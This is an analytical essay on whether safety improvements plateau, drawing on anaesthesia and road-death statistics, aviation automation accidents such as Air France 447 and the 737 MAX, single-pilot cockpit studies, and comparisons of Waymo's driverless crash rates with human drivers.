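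The limit on measurement fits best of the four meanings of a ceiling. Driverless metros may well be a safer generation of the technology than metros with drivers, but train crashes are so rare on both that it will take decades of accident data to find out.

### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetists often present their field as medicine's great success in safety. *To Err Is Human*, a 2000 report by the US Institute of Medicine, put the death rate at two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s and about one per 200,000 to 300,000 by the late 1990s. That would be at least a fortyfold improvement in under twenty years, far faster than aviation's.

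Robert Lagasse, an American anaesthetist, disputed this in a 2002 article subtitled *Model or Myth?* He reviewed published studies and the records of two hospital networks, and estimated about one anaesthesia-related death per 13,000 anaesthetics, roughly 15 to 20 times the Institute of Medicine's figure for the same period.

Much of the disagreement comes from who and what the studies count. The figure of one in 200,000 matches John Eichhorn's 1989 study of about a million patients at Harvard's hospitals, five of whom died from accidents with the anaesthetic. But Eichhorn included only patients who were healthy or had mild disease, and with only five deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 86,000 to one in 620,000. Older studies included sicker patients too. Beecher and Todd (1954), who followed almost 600,000 anaesthetics at ten American hospitals, found that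 anaesthesia was the main cause of one death per 2,680. The difference between their figure and Eichhorn's reflects both a real improvement and a change to healthier patients.

It is also hard to decide which deaths anaesthesia caused. If a patient with heart disease dies during a long operation, one reviewer may blame the anaesthetic, another the surgery and a third the disease. Bainbridge and colleagues (2012) tried to reduce this problem by pooling 87 studies from many countries and separating out deaths due solely to anaesthesia.

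| Period | Deaths due solely to anaesthesia, per million | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 2,800 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 52 | 19,000 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 34 | 29,000 |

On these figures, deaths fell by a factor of about seven and then by only a third. This looks like diminishing returns, though three data points are too few to rule out a floor. The slowdown is probably smaller than it appears, since Bainbridge and colleagues found that patients had become sicker over the decades. The average therefore understates how much safer anaesthesia has become for patients in similar health.

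The cause of the improvement, like its size, is uncertain. In the 1980s many hospitals began to use pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and warn when the blood is short of oxygen. Drugs, training and recovery rooms also improved in the same period. Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned 20,802 Danish patients to have an oximeter or not. Staff detected far more episodes of low oxygen with the device, but the trial found no difference in deaths. At Bainbridge's rate for the 1970s and 1980s, only about one patient in the trial would have died from the anaesthetic, so the trial could not have shown a reduction in these deaths even if the device had prevented all of them.

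### Road deaths

So many people die on the roads that a plateau in deaths is unmistakable, but it is hard to explain because many things affect the total. The figures below come from each country's national statistics.

| | 2000 | 2010 | 2019 | Change 2000–10 | Change 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 3,409 | 1,850 | 1,752 | −46% | −5% |
| United States | 41,945 | 32,999 | 36,355 | −21% | +10% |
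| Norway | 341 | 208 | 108 | −39% | −48% |

British road deaths nearly halved in the first decade of this century and then stopped falling. From 2012 to 2019 they stayed between 1,713 and 1,793 a year. In the United States, deaths rose partly because people drove more. After a long decline, the US death rate was about 1.1 per 100 million miles driven in both 2010 and 2019. It rose to almost 1.4 in 2021 before falling again.

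Norway's record gives reason to doubt that Britain had reached a floor. Between 2010 and 2019, annual road deaths per million people fell from about 43 to 20 in Norway, and from 30 to 27 in Britain. Norwegians drove similar cars, often in worse weather, yet their death rate fell well below the level at which Britain's had stalled. Chance can move Norway's annual total by about ten deaths, which is too little to explain a fall of 100.

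Part of the British and American stall may come from the choice of starting year. People drove less during the recession that began in 2008, especially young drivers and lorry drivers, who have high accident rates. *Why Does Road Safety Improve When Economic Times Are Hard?*, published by the International Transport Forum in 2015, attributed about two thirds of the fall in deaths between 2008 and 2010 in a group of countries to the downturn. Some of the progress before 2010 was therefore temporary, and the recovery would have pushed deaths up again even if roads and cars had kept improving at the old pace.

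A safety ceiling cannot explain the American increase, because it could stop the rate from falling but could not make it rise. American pedestrian deaths went from about 4,300 in 2010 to about 7,500 in 2022, while new cars protected their occupants better than ever. Researchers have blamed larger vehicles, mobile phones, faster roads through growing suburbs and weaker enforcement, but have not agreed on how much each contributed. Britain is closer to a case of diminishing returns. The measures that had worked there, such as seat belts, drink-driving laws and safer cars, were already widespread, and the country introduced fewer new ones.

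### How long a plateau has to last

The comparison between roads and airlines raises the question of how many flat years it takes to show that progress has stopped. Suppose that traffic is constant and an industry averages m fatal accidents a year over N years. The standard error of the estimated yearly trend is then approximately

√(12 / (m · N³))

A risk that halves every decade has a trend of about −0.07 a year. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that from no trend, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, the trend must be 2.8 times its standard error. The number of years needed is therefore roughly

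N = (19,600 / m)^(1/3)

| Fatal accidents a year | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 1,800 (about the number of British road deaths) | 2 to 3 |
| 25 (airlines in the 2000s, on Cirium's count) | 9 |
| 6 (airlines in 2021–2025, on IATA's count) | 15 |
| 1 | 27 |

By this standard, Flight International's eight flat years were almost long enough to establish a real pause. The pause may well have been real, but it ended. A long plateau is good evidence that the safety measures in use, applied at the current pace to the current mix of operators, have stopped lowering the accident rate, but it is poor evidence about measures that are untried or that only some operators have adopted.

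A change in the mix of operators can also make the overall accident rate level off while every operator is improving. For example, if safer airlines have one accident per million flights and make 80 per cent of all flights, while the rest have ten per million, the average is 2.8. If both groups cut their rates by a fifth but the riskier group's share of flights grows from 20 to 28 per cent, the average stays at 2.8. Splitting the figures by region or type of operator reveals the improvement, but it leaves fewer accidents in each group, so a clear answer takes longer. A group that averages one fatal accident a year would need 27 years of data, and by then it will probably have replaced most of its aircraft.

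## What automation gains and loses by replacing human operators

Some accidents, such as the metro derailment in Valencia, happen because an operator makes a mistake, and replacing the operator with a machine might prevent some of them. Critics argue that operators also prevent accidents, and that partial automation makes them worse at doing so.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic version of this reply is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, starts with designers who consider the operator unreliable and automate as much as they can. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues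 that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new operating level smoothly, with few actions. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from clumsy handling. The operator also needs more skill than usual when taking over, because the automation usually hands over control when something has gone wrong.

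The operator also needs to know how the plant behaves and what it is doing now. People learn how a plant behaves by running it, so Bainbridge worried that early automated plants depended on former manual operators whose successors would never gain the same knowledge. Working out what the plant is doing now takes time. Manual operators would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once.

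Monitoring an automatic system is no easier for operators. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. An alarm can detect abnormal readings, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

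The most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly take manual control, or use simulators where that is impractical, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of.

Bainbridge explains how automation can weaken the human backup, but she does not show that it makes a system less safe overall. If automation cuts the number of emergencies by 90 per cent and doubles the chance that the operator mishandles each one, accidents still fall by 80 per cent. She also cites experiments in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

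### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. The official French investigation, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), found that ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the flight control system then responded as designed. It rejected the inconsistent readings, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against leaving the safe range of flight.

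The aircraft was still flyable, but the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three pilots recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board.

According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the copilots had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings, and neither called for the lost-airspeed procedure. The stall warning added to the confusion because its computers ignored measurements taken at very low speeds. It stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled and started again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

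Regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of airspeed probe involved. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, on subjects including pilot training, simulators and cockpit design. American and European regulators now require airlines to train pilots to recognise and recover from stalls.

The accident fits Bainbridge's account closely. The automation had done nearly all the flying at that altitude, then handed over control during a failure that the pilots had never practised handling. But an engineer could draw the opposite lesson, that one remedy is automation that keeps flying through this failure. When the airspeed readings fail in level flight, pilots can keep the aircraft safe for a while by holding a known nose angle and engine power, and a computer could do the same.

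### The 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation created the emergency. Boeing had added a program called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The official Indonesian investigation, summarised in KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), found that a faulty sensor led MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots did not know MCAS existed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault immediately and override it without exceptional skill or strength. Near the end of the flight, the first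 officer was pulling on the control column with 103 pounds of force, according to *Lion Air Flight 610*, a summary of the case.

Maintenance also contributed. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and that the airline's mechanics were supposed to check it after installing it. The aircraft had a similar problem on its previous flight. That crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. But their log entry was incomplete, and the mechanics did not fix the fault.

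After this crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines how to respond to the fault. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same fault shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019. They switched off the electric motor as instructed but could not correct the tail's position with the manual wheel. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

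Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once for each high-nose event and to leave pilots enough control to overpower it. The FAA also required simulator training. Changing both the aircraft and the training was reasonable, because the designers had relied on the pilots as a backup without telling them enough to do the job.

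### What accident records leave out

A crash would have led to an official investigation, but Lion Air's previous crew landed safely, so the event left only an incomplete log entry and became widely known only after the next crew died. The BEA also studied other flights on which A330s and A340s had lost their airspeed readings while cruising, none of which crashed. Accident statistics therefore include pilots' mistakes but omit most of the failures that pilots corrected.

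Suppose an industry has ten accidents a year. Pilots cause eight of them, and the other two come from dangerous failures that pilots did not correct. If pilots correct a fraction c of such failures, there must be 2 / (1 − c) of them a year. Without pilots, and with nothing to replace their corrections, all of these failures would become accidents.

| Share of failures that pilots correct | Accidents a year with pilots | Accidents a year without pilots |
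|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 200 |

Removing the pilots reduces accidents only if the share of failures they correct is smaller than the share of accidents they cause. A real replacement would correct some failures and introduce others, so the break-even point would move. The accident record is the same in every row of the table, so we can't tell from the number of accidents blamed on operators whether removing them would help. Nor can we tell from the often-quoted share of road crashes blamed on drivers.

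It is easier to measure how often pilots deal with problems. An American working group on flight deck automation, with members from the FAA and the industry, reported in 2013 that crews manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of normal flights. At that rate, crews would have managed malfunctions on nearly eight million of the 38.7 million airline flights in 2025. But most malfunctions are minor, and a computer could handle many of them, so pilots prevent far fewer crashes than that.

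Cases in which a pilot becomes too ill to fly are better evidence, because it is clear what would happen if nobody took over. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American figures for 1980 to 1989. Scheduled airlines had 51 such cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases, leading to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The charter figures come from accident data, so they may omit cases that ended well.

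Aviation doctors use a related calculation, the "1% rule", to decide who is fit to fly. It accepts a pilot whose chance of sudden incapacitation is up to 1 per cent a year, or about one in a million per hour. It assumes that about a tenth of flying time is so close to the ground that a slow reaction could be fatal, and that the second pilot fails to recover the aircraft in about one such case in a hundred. The expected rate of crashes is then

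10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This matches the regulators' limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. With one pilot and no automatic backup, every incapacitation would cause a crash, and the rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times as high. For two-hour flights, that is two crashes per million flights, about fifty times Airbus's fatal accident rate for generation 4 aircraft. To match the second pilot, automation would have to save 999 of every 1,000 flights on which the only pilot was incapacitated.

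The assumption that the second pilot fails only once in a hundred cases is uncertain. Fifty-one recoveries out of 51 are consistent with a failure rate as high as 6 per cent. The calculation also leaves out pilots who are conscious but drowsy or confused. In a survey that Rutten and colleagues describe, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flying hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include fatigue, but even a much lower rate would far exceed the rate of sudden collapse.

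### Flying with one pilot at the controls

The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Single Pilot Commercial Aircraft* (2019) notes that airliners commonly had five crew members on the flight deck fifty years earlier, compared with two now. Accident rates fell greatly over the same period, so fewer operators need not mean more accidents. But each earlier reduction left at least two pilots who could check each other and take over, whereas the next would leave only one.

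Airbus and Dassault proposed to start with long-haul flights. One pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reported that the industry hoped this would ease a labour shortage. The European regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of whether this proposal, or a more distant one in which a single pilot would fly the whole journey, could be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

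The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. For the cruise proposal, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines about two dozen situations, from routine radio calls to fires, and assumes that a pilot would be alone for up to 150 minutes at a time.

They found several problems:

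- **Detecting incapacitation.** In an older experiment, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no device that could detect as wide a range of symptoms. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but some cargo flights carry none.
- **Staying awake.** In one experiment, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
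- **Waking the other pilot.** Grogginess after sleep can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in one of the experiments had trouble sticking to a fixed recovery period before helping. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.
- **Checking decisions.** During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned.
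- **Going to the toilet.** Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is less than the planned 150 minutes.

Some results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone rated their normal workload as comfortable, and crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. But the engine fire comparison is weak because there were few participants and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

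Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for the cruise proposal, and reached a similar conclusion about flying the whole journey with one pilot. Neither study estimated an accident rate, so the results do not show that one pilot would be less safe, or by how much. The results also apply only to current cockpits, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers enough detail to assess the new systems they had promised for monitoring pilots, checking their actions and handling failures.

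Manufacturers had argued that such systems would make up for the missing pilot. Their international association urged ICAO to prepare a plan for flights with one pilot at the controls during less critical periods, according to Fortune (2022), while Airbus said it was working with airlines and regulators on whether two pilots could safely replace three on long flights. Airbus, Dassault and Embraer also joined the study's consultation group (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*). The study did not find evidence that the new systems perform as well as a second pilot, and such evidence would be the best answer to it.

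EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" and gain experience with it on two-pilot flights before the agency considers removing a pilot. This would give the new systems a service record before they have to replace anyone, but it could also raise the standard they have to meet. A working paper submitted to ICAO's assembly argues that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot compensate for the loss of one. If the smart cockpit does make two pilots safer, regulators will have to decide whether one pilot with the new equipment must be as safe as two pilots without it or two pilots with it.

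### Removing the operator altogether

Supporters of full autonomy can accept nearly everything Bainbridge says about bored and unpractised operators, because they propose to stop relying on such operators. If the machine handles every failure itself, it never has to hand control to someone who is asleep, out of practice or unaware of what is happening.

The single-pilot study gives this argument some support. Rutten and colleagues point out that an aircraft whose only pilot might collapse at any time must be able to complete nearly the whole flight by itself, including the landing. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and decide what to do when something unforeseen happened, which is the job Bainbridge thought people did badly. Such an aircraft would need most of the technology for full autonomy and would still have the handover problem.

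An aircraft without a pilot still depends on people. Designers have to set the conditions in which it may operate and decide in advance what it should do when sensors disagree, an engine fails or an airport closes. Maintainers have to calibrate sensors, install updates and notice faults that a pilot might have reported after a flight. The 737 MAX crashes show that mistakes in this work can be fatal even with two pilots on board to correct them.

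Relying on designers instead of operators to handle failures may improve safety. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure. A designer can spend months on a failure that a pilot would have to diagnose in seconds, and colleagues can review the answer. But the designer has to foresee the failure, while the pilot only has to deal with the one that occurs. The gain therefore depends on how many of the failures that pilots now correct are foreseeable, and accident records do not show this.

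Remote staff may also take over part of the pilot's job. In one plan that Rutten and colleagues discuss, an operator on the ground supervises several flights and helps one directly when it has a problem. This operator may be bored for hours, then have to understand an emergency within minutes, and can do nothing if the data link fails. A storm could also cause problems for several flights at once. Giving each flight its own ground operator would avoid some of these problems but would save no staff compared with keeping the second pilot on board.

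How much a system still needs human help depends largely on whether it can stop safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and noted that this is not possible for an aircraft in flight. A driverless train can usually brake to a halt and a driverless car can often pull over, so their designers can use stopping as the response to many unforeseen failures. An autonomous airliner would have to keep flying, choose an airport and land with whatever equipment still worked.

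## Driverless cars: predicted limits and the record so far

One driverless taxi company, Waymo, publishes figures for both crashes and mileage. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, and 82 per cent fewer involving any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Earlier predictions of what driverless cars could achieve ranged from much smaller improvements to nearly perfect safety.

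### Early predictions

For each crash covered in a 2015 report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, investigators identified a "critical reason", meaning the last failure in the chain of events before the crash. In 94 per cent of cases, that was something the driver did or failed to do. NHTSA warned that the critical reason was not the same as the cause. If a driver misjudges a gap while turning left at a junction where a hedge blocks the view, the misjudgement comes last, but trimming the hedge might also have prevented the crash. People promoting driverless cars nonetheless said for years that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes, which suggests that removing the driver could prevent almost all of them.

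The claim also leaves out the mistakes that automated cars and other road users will make. Suppose that every crash involves two cars and one careless driver. A car that never makes a mistake will avoid the half of its crashes that its own driver would have caused, but can avoid the other half only by getting out of the way. The 94 per cent figure could at best apply if machines drove every car.

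A 2020 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, was more pessimistic. It sorted crashes by type of driver error and concluded that driverless cars would prevent only a minority of them if their sole advantages over human drivers were better perception and freedom from drink and fatigue. Most of the rest came from choices such as driving too fast for the conditions. A driverless car would avoid those crashes only if its makers put safety ahead of passengers' wish to arrive sooner. The study's estimate applies only to cars that copy human choices, whereas Waymo designs its cars to obey the speed limit. People have still quoted the study as a ceiling on driverless cars.

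Waymo predicted how its software would perform by simulating it in reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, since many fatal crashes start with speeding, drink or distraction. The second is more informative, because it suggests that a careful car can avoid most of the fatal crashes that other drivers' mistakes would cause. But Waymo was testing its own software, and the simulations started from crashes that humans had, so they could not reveal crashes that only a driverless car would have.

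### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo knows its own crashes and mileage precisely, so the main difficulty is estimating how often humans would have crashed. It starts by counting the crashes in police records that involved passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, and divides by official estimates of the miles people drove there. It then makes three adjustments that greatly change the result.

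The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate also counts vehicles, dividing the number of its vehicles that crashed by the miles its fleet drove. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

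Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without this correction, the benchmark for injuries would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or for crashes that set off an airbag.

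Finally, Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive:

benchmark = sum over districts of (share of Waymo's miles in the district × human crash rate in the district)

Suppose human drivers have eight injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20 per cent of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If a taxi fleet does 60 per cent of its driving downtown, the human average weighted to the fleet's mix of driving is 5.6. A fleet with a rate of 3.0 would look 6 per cent safer than humans against the unweighted average and 46 per cent safer against the weighted one. The weighted comparison is fairer because it accounts for where the fleet drives.

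Waymo cannot adjust the human benchmark for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo does more of its driving at night than human drivers do, and too high if it does less. Minor crashes are even harder to compare, because nobody has a good count of the ones human drivers don't report. For this reason, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, found their comparison of all crashes with any damage or injury inconclusive.

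### What an outside study found

The best check on Waymo's claims is IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers 2021 to 2024. Its researchers took the reports that driverless car companies must send to NHTSA and discarded duplicates and events that were not crashes on public roads, leaving 736 crashes. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. An airbag deployment was enough, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met this standard, including 64 involving Waymo cars without a human driver.

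Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance in the same places, and the Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between 59 and 75 per cent. The researchers also had to judge which crashes people would report, which adds uncertainty. If they wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they included, the reduction would be 36 per cent. It would disappear only if they wrongly excluded more than 130.

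IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results differ much more for individual cities. The table compares Waymo's latest injury figures with the IIHS results for all police-reportable crashes.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | IIHS, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
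| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not covered |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's data but a much smaller one in the IIHS study. Austin's result rests on few crashes because Waymo only began limited service there in 2024, but this doesn't explain San Francisco's. The two columns measure different things, and a car could avoid nearly all injuries while still having many minor collisions. Gaps in police records may also contribute. Waymo (2025) says in its data release notes that Californian records systematically miss crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But the IIHS reduction in Los Angeles, which is also in California, is 71 per cent, so missing records explain at most part of the difference.

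Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. Differences between cities in how Waymo compares with human drivers therefore come mostly from the estimated human injury rate, which is less certain than Waymo's.

### Slow streets, empty cars and missing data

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports researchers' objections to Waymo's figures. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said it was unfair to compare Waymo's driving with ordinary human driving because Waymo had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark partly accounts for this, since it leaves out freeways and gives most weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The comparison could still be unfair if Waymo's cars take quieter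 streets within a district. The objection is much stronger against applying the 82 per cent figure to motorways, country roads or snow.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that about half of Waymo's Californian mileage is driven with nobody in the car. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so these miles could lower Waymo's injury-crash rate. In the worst case, if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and every injury crash happened in the other half, the rate with passengers on board would be twice 0.67, or 1.34 per million miles, still 64 per cent below the human benchmark. The true effect is probably much smaller, because many of the injured are outside the Waymo. Pedestrian injury crashes are 93 per cent below the benchmark, and crashes that set off an airbag, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, are 82 per cent below it.

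The average human driver is a low standard in some respects, since the average includes people who are drunk or driving old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo used insurance claims over 25 million miles to test the effect of car age. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers as a whole and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. There is no comparable crash rate for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

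Koopman and Liu also doubted whether miles driven before a software update are good evidence of safety after it. Koopman proposed that companies "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo now drives enough miles that this would be practical for measuring injury crashes. Its published figures imply about 27 injury crashes between April and June 2026, compared with about 161 expected from the benchmark. Those three months of data alone support an estimated reduction of 76 to 89 per cent. But resetting the count cannot show in advance whether the next update is safe, and it leaves far too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

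Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued that nobody outside Waymo knows how much remote staff contribute to its safety record. An outside auditor found that Waymo's use of remote staff met industry standards. The crash rate describes cars and remote staff working together, so the staff's help does not make the comparison with human drivers unfair. But we can't credit the whole result to the software, or assume that the crash rate would stay as low if each employee had to help more cars.

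A more serious gap is that all these results concern one company, Waymo. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by Cruise, 10 by Zoox and 10 by other firms, but could not calculate crash rates because those companies do not publish their mileage. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* notes that Tesla removes descriptions of what happened from its crash reports. The Chinese service Apollo Go claims more than 118 million driverless miles, but China's government publishes no crash data. A company with a bad record has less reason to publish its mileage, so it would be a mistake to treat Waymo as typical.

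### Whether the gains have levelled off

Waymo's headline figures have hardly changed. Its editions for December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 all report 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Each edition also gives the number of crashes avoided, so we can calculate the totals. For example, if 35 fewer serious crashes is a reduction of 92.11 per cent, human drivers would have had 38 and Waymo had three.

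| Data up to | Miles | Injury crashes, expected of humans | Injury crashes, Waymo | Serious crashes, expected of humans | Serious crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 666 | 122 | 38 | 3 |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 863 | 156 | 50 | 3 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 1,024 | 183 | 58 | 3 |

Earlier figures are hard to compare with later ones. The Washington Times (2024) reported 73 per cent fewer injury crashes when Waymo first published its data page, in September 2024. A month later Waymo began to include injuries of unknown severity and to weight the benchmark by district, so the rise from 73 to 82 per cent does not necessarily mean that the cars improved.

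The flat 82 per cent is also weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks, because each edition includes all the miles in the one before. Even if Waymo had had no injury crashes in the miles added since December, the published reduction would have risen only to 88 per cent. Counted separately, the 100.6 million added miles had about 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 per million in the earlier miles. After allowing for chance, the new rate could be from 38 per cent lower than the old one to 15 per cent higher. The data are therefore consistent with either a plateau or an improvement of a third.

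Waymo also widened its operating domain during these months, which could have hidden an improvement. According to Waymo (2026), it connected its service areas around San Francisco, added airport trips and included Atlanta for the first time.

The published reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 to 94 and then 95 per cent because Waymo's total stayed at three while its mileage grew. Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes in the added miles, and Waymo apparently had none. But if its true reduction had stayed at 92 per cent, we would have expected only 1.6, with about a one in five chance of none. Three crashes where humans would have had 58 is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent, so the difference between 92 and 95 per cent has little meaning.

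The count of three may also be too low. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by publication. Recent crashes are the most likely to be affected. Two more serious cases would lower the latest reduction to 91 per cent, which would still be impressive but would remove the apparent improvement.

### How much other drivers contribute

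If most of Waymo's remaining crashes are other people's fault, better software may not be able to prevent them. To examine this possibility, Kai Williams and a colleague at the newsletter Understanding AI read Waymo's reports to NHTSA from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. They found 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
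| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user hit a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 72 of the 78, or 92 per cent, someone else ran into the Waymo. The descriptions come from Waymo, however, and the Waymo may still have been at fault in some of these cases, because a car can provoke a collision by braking for no good reason or stopping in a bad place. In one case a Waymo stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and another driver hit it from behind.

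Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars were in 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. The benchmark for human drivers predicts 169, but it counts both the cars that strike and the cars that are struck. If the two are about equally common, human drivers would have been hit from behind in about 85 such crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes, and in every rear-end collision involving a Waymo, the Waymo was the car that was struck. If that holds for the rest, Waymo's cars almost never run into the car ahead but are hit from behind about as often as cars driven by humans.

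The pattern is very different at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and the benchmark predicts 404. Even if a blameless human driver would have been in only half of the predicted crashes, Waymo has avoided more than 90 per cent of the crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused. This agrees with the Chandler simulations. A car that watches in every direction can often brake for someone who runs a red light, but it has fewer options when it is waiting at the light and the driver behind fails to stop.

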